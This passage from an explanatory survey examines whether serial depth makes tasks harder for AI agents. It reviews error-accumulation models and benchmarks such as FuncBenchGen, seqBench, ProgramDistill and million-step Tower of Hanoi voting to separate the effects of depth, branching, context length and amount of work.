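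Suppose an agent has to find which of 1,000 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. It can test the program after any change, but it has to read the output itself to judge whether the fault is present. If it runs q tests in a round, it can cut the number of candidate changes by a factor of q + 1.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
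| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The agent can use fewer rounds by doing more work. It wouldn't need to make this trade if a script could recognise the fault, because in one turn the script could run all ten rounds of the search that needs the least work. A turn can therefore include several rounds of questions, unless the agent itself has to interpret each answer, in which case it covers only one.

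In some problems, no practical number of extra questions can replace asking in successive rounds. Balkanski and Singer study how to choose k of n items when each new item adds less value the more items the solver already has. An example is choosing sites for k shops so that as many people as possible live near one. The solver can learn a set's value only by asking. The standard greedy method adds the best remaining item in each round, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value but takes k rounds.

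Their own method takes about log n rounds and guarantees close to a third of the best value. In each round it evaluates random sets of the remaining items. If these sets are valuable enough, it adds the best one to the solution. Otherwise it discards the items that contribute little, which are a large fraction of those remaining. Ene and Nguyễn (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, raised the guarantee to almost 63%, still with a number of rounds that grows only as log n. According to *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (2020), getting arbitrarily close to 63% requires a polynomially large number of rounds. Accepting a rough answer can thus reduce the depth of interaction as well as the depth of calculation.

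Balkanski and Singer also proved that log n rounds are close to the minimum. With log n / (12 log log n) rounds, no algorithm can reliably achieve even a 1/log n share of the best value. Like the circuit theorems, this result applies to very large inputs, and for a million items the formula gives less than one round. But it does not depend on TC ≠ P or any similar conjecture. The solver lacks information that only the environment can provide, so a faster computer or a deeper model would not help.

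Real environments are more predictable than the unknown function in this theory, and an agent can often guess what it would see. Huang and colleagues found signs of this by limiting the number of turns on existing benchmark tasks. Successful runs at the tightest limit contained about as many lines of commands (1.06 times) as successful runs without a limit. But on tasks that the agent could finish in a single turn, it wrote 1.98 times as many tokens when it had only that turn. It did the same work but reasoned about the environment instead of looking at it, which is possible only when the environment is predictable.

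## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent that can reason in writing and use tools can usually carry out as many serial steps as a task needs. But over a long task, even a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure. Whether this makes a deep task harder than a wide one depends mainly on what happens after a mistake.

### When every step must be right

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, errors are independent, and any mistake causes the task to fail. The chance of success is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and 60 steps, it is about 0.55.

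Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

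Only the amount of work matters here, as with the file conversions and the clue hunt, so independent errors cannot make a deep task harder than a wide one of equal size.

Dropping the assumption of independence changes less than one might expect. Let eᵢ be the per-step error rate at step i, meaning the chance of getting that step wrong when everything before it was right. The chance of getting all n steps right is exactly

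(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ).

If a single mistake fails the task, the agent's behaviour after its first mistake can't affect the outcome. Depth then lowers the chance of success only if it raises the error rate of an agent that has made no mistakes so far. That could happen if, for example, a long series of intermediate results is hard to keep track of.

### What happens after a mistake

Many tasks are more forgiving, and for these the order of the steps matters. In a wide task, a mistake spoils one result. In a chain, an unnoticed mistake spoils every result after it, unless a wrong input happens to lead back to a right answer. With 60 steps at 99%, the expected number of correct results is

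- np = 59.4 in the wide task;
- p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) ≈ 44.8 in the chain.

If the user accepts up to three wrong results, the wide task passes 99.7% of the time and the chain 56%. If a reviewer marks the wrong results at the end, the agent has to redo an average of 0.6 results in the wide task and 15.2 in the chain.

Independent parts can also be retried separately. Suppose the agent can test whether a result is right and gets a second attempt when it is wrong. In the wide task, the agent can test each part and redo only the ones that fail, but in a chain where only the final result has a test, it has to repeat the whole chain.

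| Steps | One attempt | Two attempts at the whole task | Two attempts at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54.7% | 79.5% | 99.4% |
| 600 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 94.2% |

The last column also applies to a chain if the agent can test every intermediate result before continuing, as a programmer does by running tests after each edit. So the large differences in the table come from where the tests are, and depth matters because chains often lack tests between steps.

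A model may also make more errors if earlier mistakes stay in its context, the text it reads before producing the next token. This could happen in a wide task too, but an agent can start each independent part with an empty context, whereas a step in a chain needs at least the result of the previous step.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore used human working time and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

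S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life and equals METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more parameter, but he made no formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, whereas Ord's curves predict 0.32. *seqBench* (2025) also reports that success rates on generated puzzles decline exponentially as the solution path gets longer. Its fitted curves correspond to a success rate per step of 98.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54% for Llama-3.2-3B.

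If the half-life model were exact, knowing a task's depth would not improve predictions based on human working time, since sixty one-minute subtasks would be as hard as one sixty-minute task. Ord interprets the model's fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many sequential subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The inference about recovery is reasonable, but the fit is not evidence that the subtasks are sequential, because the formula is the same for subtasks in any order.

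People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks. They may be better at correcting mistakes, though Ord notes that pooling people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

Agents turned out to deviate in the same direction. As Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Fergus Hamilton fitted the data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve,

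S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is smaller. Hamilton's estimates were 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, and Ord then accepted that agents probably don't have a constant rate. The difference is large for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes if κ = 1, but only about 30 seconds if κ = 0.6.

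Zhao objects that a curve drawn across different tasks can't show how the failure rate changes within one task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest, and its failure rate is constant within every task. Its average success is 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would drop from 47% to 22%. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easy tasks. Zhao proves that the declining curves are compatible with a failure rate that is constant, or even rising, within each task.

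Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no good evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The rate seemed to rise for several leading models, but in the newer data this rise disappeared when Zhao included only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

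### Longer tasks and longer contexts

Zhao tested a version of that assumption by giving models a starting number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, and having them compute xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ at each step. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B got the shared 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in a 96-step task than in a 48-step task.

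The error rate also rose within a run. If it were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. Qwen3-8B's success rate on the full 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao restarted the model at step 25 with the correct value, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the loss on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input. A comparison with independent calculations did not settle whether the loss is worse when calculations depend on each other. These are small models on one artificial task, but the result is a reason not to treat the per-step error rate as a fixed property of a model.

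In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effects of step count and context length. Nine models tracked account balances, followed a variable through a series of assignments, or applied edits to a string, with 2 to 32 operations per task. Mittal presented the same tasks in three ways and measured how fast the log-odds of success fell with each doubling of the number of operations.

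| What the model received | Change per doubling |
|---|---|
| One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
| One operation per turn, with the current state and only recent history | −0.69 |
| All operations in a single turn | −0.40 |

The models did best with the full history at every length. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and that a long context does not. The third row suggests that the turns themselves do not cause the decline. The second row is harder to interpret, because cutting the history shortens the context but also deletes earlier working that the model may need. It shows that crude truncation is a bad remedy, but it does not show that a long context is harmless, and Zhao's longer lists did cause errors.

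Mittal's fourth task requires real interaction. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of nodes, and it learns where the next node is only by inspecting the current one, so the interaction depth grows with the number of hops. These are the success rates of four of the models:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
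| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Every published rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's results are hard to reconcile with a constant error rate per hop. An error rate that gives 20% success at eight hops would give 45% at four, but the model succeeded in every four-hop run. All nine models were old by 2026. Mittal did not test whether they could inspect 16 nodes whose locations they already knew, so the collapse may come from the number of inspections rather than the need to make them in order.

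Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. These averages include steps taken after a mistake, so they reflect both the per-step error rate and the effects of earlier errors.

### How earlier mistakes affect later ones

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these effects. The prompt contains a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to make its own plan. Most of the models tested got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

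Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues the pattern when its history is full of mistakes.

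Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, can't explain why error-free runs became rare, since a model with no errors in its history has none to condition on. It matters when the user can tolerate some mistakes or the agent can repair them, because it makes a partly wrong run worse.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Their context left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers helped only partly. Removing old history also reduced the effect. This seems to conflict with Mittal's result, but in this task the model needs only a running total from the past.

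Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested got beyond six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025 and don't describe current models. They also don't measure serial depth, because a solver can add separate pairs of numbers at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that the task is in theory parallelisable.

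Newer models still do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one task fell to about a fifth of its initial level by 13 stages. The same model declined much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which suggests that the software around a model can prevent much of the decline. Worlds with more stages also require more work, which may explain part of the drop.

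Errors in the context still affect some newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on spatial reasoning questions with and without two wrong answers earlier in the conversation. Across questions, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. The wrong answers thus changed which questions the models could solve, though these correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

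In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count over many steps when they wrote it down each time and only had to add one. This is easier than the running total of Sinha and colleagues, which needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at each step. But inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the count far more than the processing of individual items. This is some evidence that a value carried from step to step is more easily disrupted than work done within one step.

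### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three tasks in 6,000 trials, varying the number of steps from 5 to 50. In the first task, the model tracks a 3 × 3 grid of numbers through a series of rotations and shifts. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. The third adds alliances and rivalries among ten parties one at a time, and after each addition the model must work out all the relationships that follow.

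For each model and task, the benchmark reports p_d, defined as the chance that the model gets the next state right when the current one is right. Chapra and colleagues chose the value for which p_d^N best matched the share of successful trials at each number of steps N, rather than counting correct steps.

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
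| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.500 |

The values of 0.500 are the lowest that the fitting procedure allowed, and mean only that the models almost never succeeded.

The per-step rate is useful when the curve fits. For Claude on the variables task, it predicts 52% at 50 steps, and the observed rate was 55%. On the grid, it predicts 48% at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, but Claude scored 25% and 10%. Claude's score hardly changed beyond 20 steps, so a single per-step rate describes its errors there poorly. Some successes were also lucky, since 14.5% of correct final answers across the benchmark followed at least one wrong intermediate step. For Claude on the alliances task, the share was 56%.

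If every step must be right, a run fails at its first error, and later errors make no difference. Success can therefore fall faster than p_d^N only if the error rate also rises in runs that are still correct. Chapra and colleagues call p_d^N optimistic because an early error corrupts later steps, but that doesn't follow from their definition of p_d.

The paper attributes the collapse on the alliances task to a limit of the transformer architecture. But the amount of work per step differs greatly across the three tasks. A new alliance may require the model to reconsider up to 45 pairs of parties, while a grid operation moves at most nine numbers. The low figure for alliances may therefore reflect the extra work in each step. The format also mattered, since adding position markers raised Claude's score at 15 steps from 0% to 20%. The benchmark included no reasoning models, so the limits it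 found don't apply to late-2026 systems.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without mistakes or tools. Such long chains would be out of reach if errors always accumulated as pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting a million steps right would be below 10⁻⁴³⁰.

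The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Each call therefore depended on the one before, but the prompts left out the longer history of moves.

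For each move, the system sampled answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then 99.9%. The number of votes needed per move grows as the logarithm of the number of moves. The votes on one move can run in parallel, so voting adds computation at each step but hardly any serial depth.

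The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and k was 3. The task had to be split finely to keep the cost down. At p = 0.99, the formulas imply that giving each call 500 moves instead of one would make the whole job over a hundred times as expensive, because two samples would rarely agree on all 500.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which made two wrong votes on the same move less common.

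This is strong evidence that errors need not accumulate along a chain of dependent calls, but weaker evidence about deep tasks, because the Tower of Hanoi isn't deep by the definition used here. The disk that moves at step m depends only on how many times 2 divides m, so a solver could work out all the moves in parallel. The task also had a known strategy, a natural division into steps and a position that fits on one line. Few office or programming tasks have all three.

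Isolating each step also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, notes that this method stops errors from building up in the context. But a model given only the current position cannot detect a mistake made in an earlier call, so the mistake carries into later steps unless a vote or some other check catches it.

### Long solutions and short ones

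The Tower of Hanoi was already well known in AI research because of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, a team at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The number of moves did not predict where a model failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With ten disks, it often made its first error only after about 100 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first invalid move after only about four valid ones.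 A success rate per move high enough for 31 moves should be more than enough for 11, so the two puzzles must have very different error rates per move.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues instead that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Other puzzles require a search among many options, and the written solution contains only a small part of that work. Both accounts are plausible, and neither explains the difference by the length of the chain.

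The models also failed at about the same number of disks when the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models had the plan but made mistakes carrying it out. In a result that resembles Zhao's, Claude got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, even though the shortest solutions to both puzzles start with the same 1,023 moves.

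*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeats the tests on both puzzles, points out that some of the original River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Scores on those are meaningless, but the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so the objection does not apply to it.

Models did far better on the Tower of Hanoi when they were allowed to answer with a program. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* describes a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, and they used under 5,000 tokens. The same approach should work for River Crossing with three pairs, because six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have at most 128 arrangements, which a short program can search.

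## Experiments that vary how steps depend on one another

To test whether depth itself makes tasks harder, researchers need to keep the number of operations fixed and change only the dependencies, as in the comparison between the file conversions and the clue hunt. Few published experiments do this. Most lengthen a chain, which adds both steps and dependencies.

Experiments that rearrange a task's steps need to control for more than the number of operations, because a new arrangement can also change how hard each step is or how much the agent has to read. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) controls for the amount of reading. It asks models for the value of a chain of nested functions, each of which adds a small number, and pads every prompt with comment lines to 26 lines of code. But the amount of work isn't fixed, because a chain of eight functions needs eight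 additions and a chain of three needs only three.

### Ten function calls in different arrangements

FuncBenchGen, a benchmark by Maekawa and colleagues, comes closest to the ideal. The agent gets a list of functions with made-up names, the values of some variables and the name of a target variable. Each function's description states only its input and output types, which the agent must use to work out which functions take their inputs from the outputs of others. The agent can make several calls at once. A call with wrong inputs returns a random number instead of an error, so the agent may not notice the mistake.

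In the main depth experiment, every task needs ten different calls. Maekawa and colleagues measure depth as the number of links in the longest chain, which is one less than the number of calls in it.

| Arrangement | Their depth | Calls in the longest chain | Calls possible at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: nine functions feed the target function | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Two published examples in between | 5 | 6 | 2 and 4 |
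| Path: each function feeds the next | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Only the environment can supply the outputs, so the depth here is interaction depth. An agent can finish the star in two turns but needs ten for the path, where each step depends on the one before it.

GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the star tasks and less than 30% of the tasks at depths 4 to 8. Other models also did worse on deeper graphs. If all ten calls had to be right and were equally hard, a 90% success rate would mean an error rate of about 1% per call, and a 30% success rate would mean about 11%. Both kinds of task require ten calls, so the difference must come from how the calls are arranged.

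Some of the drop after depth 1 may come from harder matching rather than greater depth. A star has nine links and can't have more, because a link between two of the outer functions would lengthen the longest chain. In deeper graphs, the generator can add up to 20 random links, and each one is another input the agent has to match to the right output. The first nine calls in a star are also unusually easy because they use variables that the prompt lists by name. Maekawa and colleagues had found that linking all the functions by name made the problem too easy.

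### Why the longest chain was not the hardest

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9 than at depths 5 to 7. If depth were the only cause of failure, the path should have been the hardest arrangement because it is the deepest. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that fewer branches make each decision simpler. In a path, the agent always has one useful call to make next. In a graph of medium depth, several functions may be ready while others wait for values from different stages, and the agent has to keep track of all of them.

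With only ten functions, depth and branching can't vary independently. A graph of depth 9 has no side branches, while a graph of depth 5 must have four functions outside its longest chain. The depth curve therefore mixes the effects of both depth and branching. Combining many values doesn't seem hard in itself, since the last function in a star takes nine inputs. The difficulty may come from combining values that become available at different times.

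The recovery is weak evidence, though. Each model had 50 runs at each depth, so a success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Qwen3 solved only 8% of the ten-function tasks overall, so its recovery comes from only a few runs. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not recover.

The agents' mistakes also suggest that keeping track of values was a large part of the problem. For every model, about two thirds or more of the faulty calls used a variable whose value the agent had not yet obtained, and for GPT-5 the share was 80%. Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each result came with a list of all the values found so far. On tasks with five functions, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The list added no new information and did not shorten the chain, so many of the earlier failures were not due to a limit on serial steps.

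### Newer models on dependent tasks

FuncBenchGen's experiments used seven models from 2025. *ArbiGraph* (2026) tested newer open-weight models with a fixed-size design. Each instance combines 18 tasks of the same kind, and the same tasks appear in every arrangement. In every condition, accuracy was lower than predicted from the models' performance on single tasks. On chains of mathematics problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 31.3%, compared with a predicted 73.7%.

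The size of the instance, rather than the chain, may explain much of this loss and could explain all of it. Longer lists of coefficients caused errors in Zhao's calculations in a similar way. The first task in a chain depends on no other task, yet Qwen's accuracy on it fell from 98.4% when the task was alone to 92.9% when it was part of a chain. The chance of getting 18 tasks right is about 75% at 98.4% accuracy per task, close to the prediction, but about 27% at 92.9%, which is lower than Qwen's actual score.

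GPT-6 Astra, a late-2026 model, has little trouble with a long chain when the steps are easy and it knows their order. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) built chains of 16 competition mathematics problems, each of which uses an earlier answer. In a single call, Astra got the final answer right on 65 of 70 chains. It solved all 70 when the software ran the problems one at a time, passed on only the results that each one needed and verified the answers. The experiment had no comparison with 16 independent problems, so it can't show whether the dependencies lowered accuracy. Astra might do worse in a task like FuncBenchGen, where it would have to find the order itself.

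### Three ways to make a maze harder

In *seqBench*, the model reads facts about connected rooms, locked doors and keys, and has to write out the actions that lead to the goal. Only one of the benchmark's three separate controls changes how the steps depend on one another without simply adding more steps.

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical depth | Number of actions in the best solution | Size of the maze, number of keys, no irrelevant facts | Falls to almost zero |
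| Backtracking | Number of detours to fetch a key | Solution length, within a range of 40 to 60 actions | Falls for all models |
| Noise | Number of irrelevant facts | Number of keys, and the same range of solution lengths | Falls from over 70% to about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Increasing logical depth adds both steps and dependencies, because each move starts in the room where the last one ended. Logical depth also overstates serial depth as defined here. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two rooms, and a solver could join short stretches of that route in pairs instead of following it one move at a time.

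Backtracking is closer to the fixed-size design. A locked door late in the route can force a detour much earlier, so the model can't choose every move from the nearby rooms alone. The dependencies are still simple, because fetching a key never requires opening another locked door. But solutions range from 40 to 60 actions, and mazes with more detours may have longer ones. On the benchmark's fitted curve, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate falls by about 13 percentage points over that range, so length could explain part of the backtracking effect.

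Adding irrelevant facts eliminated most of Gemini's successes, even though it added no steps to the solution. Changing the order of the facts made little difference. In other experiments, if deeper tasks also give the agent more irrelevant material to read, failures caused by that material may look like an effect of depth.

### Restoring features of a web application

In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a task closer to ordinary programming. The agent gets a web application with some features removed and must restore them so that recorded user actions work again. It can use a complete version in a browser but can't see that version's code.

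The features form chains in which a user needs one before the next. In a project-planning application, for example, a user has to set up an account before creating a board, and has to create a board with cards before editing a card. Restoration depth is the number of removed features along such a chain. These are the success rates of the three best models at the two ends of the range:

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 8 |
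|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 32% |

There were 50 tasks at depth 1 and 25 at depth 8, so the figures for depth 8 are uncertain by almost 20 points either way.

Kim and colleagues checked whether longer contexts could explain the decline. From depth 1 to depth 8, the median prompt size per step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth had happened by depth 4, but success continued to fall after that. They also compared runs with similar prompt sizes. These are the average success rates across all nine models they tested:

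| Mean prompt size per step | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success falls with depth in every row, so context length is not the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because runs with longer prompts did worse at depths 1 and 4. But a struggling agent also tends to produce a longer history, so the table can't show whether longer prompts cause failures or result from them.

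A more serious problem for the depth explanation is that deeper tasks also require more work. A depth-8 task contains eight repairs, while a depth-1 task contains one. On average, the agent has 9.3 times as many lines of code to restore, and the recorded tests contain 10.7 times as many browser actions. The agent passes only if all the repairs work. If each repair succeeded independently at the depth-1 rate, Opus 5 would pass 72% of the depth-8 tasks and Sol 51%. Both passed 32%, so repairs seem to become harder when an agent has to make several of them.

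Dependence is only one possible reason, because the agents also spent less effort on each repair in the deeper tasks. They looked at the complete application 8.5 times per repair, down from 34.6, and checks of their own version fell by a similar proportion. An agent with eight unrelated repairs might also spend less effort on each one. When agents had to rebuild whole applications from almost nothing, 59% of the 977 failures that Kim and colleagues analysed involved behavior that the agent had never looked at in the complete version. This suggests that the agents didn't cover all of a large task, which can happen without a long chain of dependent steps.

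A programmer doesn't necessarily have to restore the features in the order a user needs them. An agent could write the code for editing cards before the code for creating them, although it would have trouble testing the editing code. The repairs do affect one another, however, because they often involve the same code. When Kim and colleagues combined the removals automatically, they needed a language model to resolve conflicts in 26% of tasks at depth 2 and 90% at depth 8. A control with eight repairs from separate chains in the same application would help distinguish the effect of these connections from that of having more to do.

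### Branches and chains in travel bookings

In travel bookings, branches seem harder for a model to handle than a single chain. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 requests about hotels, flights, car rentals, attractions and taxis. They measured the share of required turns that the model completed correctly before its first failure. Qwen3-8B did worse on requests with longer dependency chains. It also did worse when one result fed several parallel branches than when the calls formed a single line, both before and after further training.

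This agrees with FuncBenchGen's slight recovery on paths, but the comparison doesn't hold the amount of work constant, because a request with branches can contain more calls than a single chain of the same depth. A request with branches can also require several correct calls in one turn, which could lower this score without making any single call harder.

The model's errors don't point to depth as the main problem either. Before training, when the model chose the right function, it got wrong 14.7% of the values it had to take from the user's request, compared with 7.9% of those it had to take from earlier results. Cheng and colleagues conclude that passing on results is not the main bottleneck. The model was small, and most requests were short, with an average of 3.26 steps.

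The software around a model may contribute to the difficulty with branches. In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that many early agents worked through a task as one sequence of thoughts and actions. This format suits a single chain but doesn't represent parallel operations well.

### When length and depth rise together

The fall from 39% to 13% between the shortest and longest tasks in *DynamicMCPBench*, described in the first section, looks much like the results of the controlled experiments. The benchmark defines a task's length as the depth of its dependency chain but reports it as a number of tools, and these can be very different. In its worked example, the agent compares the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and the reference solution makes 11 calls to collect prices, earnings and accounts. None of the calls needs another's result,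 so the agent could make them all at once.

The scoring may also penalise larger tasks. An agent fails if the scorer can't find every required effect, and the scorer is more likely to miss one when there are more of them. Annotators who reviewed one model's results would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the scorer had failed.

Tasks in which one tool's output feeds the next were among the hardest categories, with an average success rate of about 14%. But models did about equally badly on tasks that required choosing between similar tools on different servers. Length and depth also rise together in *PlanBench-XL* (2026). Accuracy fell as the shortest valid solution became longer, and it fell more steeply when some tools were blocked.

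### Depth, branching and amount of work as separate causes

FuncBenchGen also allows the opposite comparison, with depth held constant while the number of calls changes. At depth 9, GPT-5 solved some tasks with 10 functions but none with 40. So depth alone doesn't determine success either. The 30 additional functions add work and create side branches, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

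The evidence that the arrangement of steps matters is fairly strong, but the evidence that depth matters is weaker. The best comparison is between the star and the deeper graphs, which also differ in their number of links and in how easy the first calls are. The evidence for branching is weaker still, since it consists of a small recovery in three models and a comparison of requests that may differ in size. A better experiment would vary depth and branching separately while keeping the number of calls and links constant. It would also give some agents the correct order in advance, to measure how much of the difficulty comes from finding the order and how much from following it.

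The evidence that depth and branching are different problems is better for planning inside a model. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) varied both in tasks where models had to plan ahead without writing down the plan. After training on the task, Qwen2.5-7B could handle more branches than a small transformer trained from scratch, but it could not plan any deeper. It failed at depth 4 with every number of branches. Much larger models could plan only slightly deeper. These results are consistent with the limits on a single forward pass, but they may not apply to agents, which can write down their plans.

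Artificial tasks also can't show how much depth matters in ordinary work, where depth may vary less or coincide with other kinds of difficulty. On 105 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.31 between interaction depth and pass rates after controlling for the amount of work.

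## Measuring the depth of terminal tasks

That correlation comes from the most direct test so far of whether depth predicts success on realistic tasks. In a terminal task, an agent types commands to install software, set up services or repair programs. Huang and colleagues sampled 734 such tasks from six existing datasets, estimated the interaction depth of the 401 that their main test model could solve, and compared it with other models' pass rates. They also built 105 new, much deeper tasks.

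### Work and depth for an ideal agent

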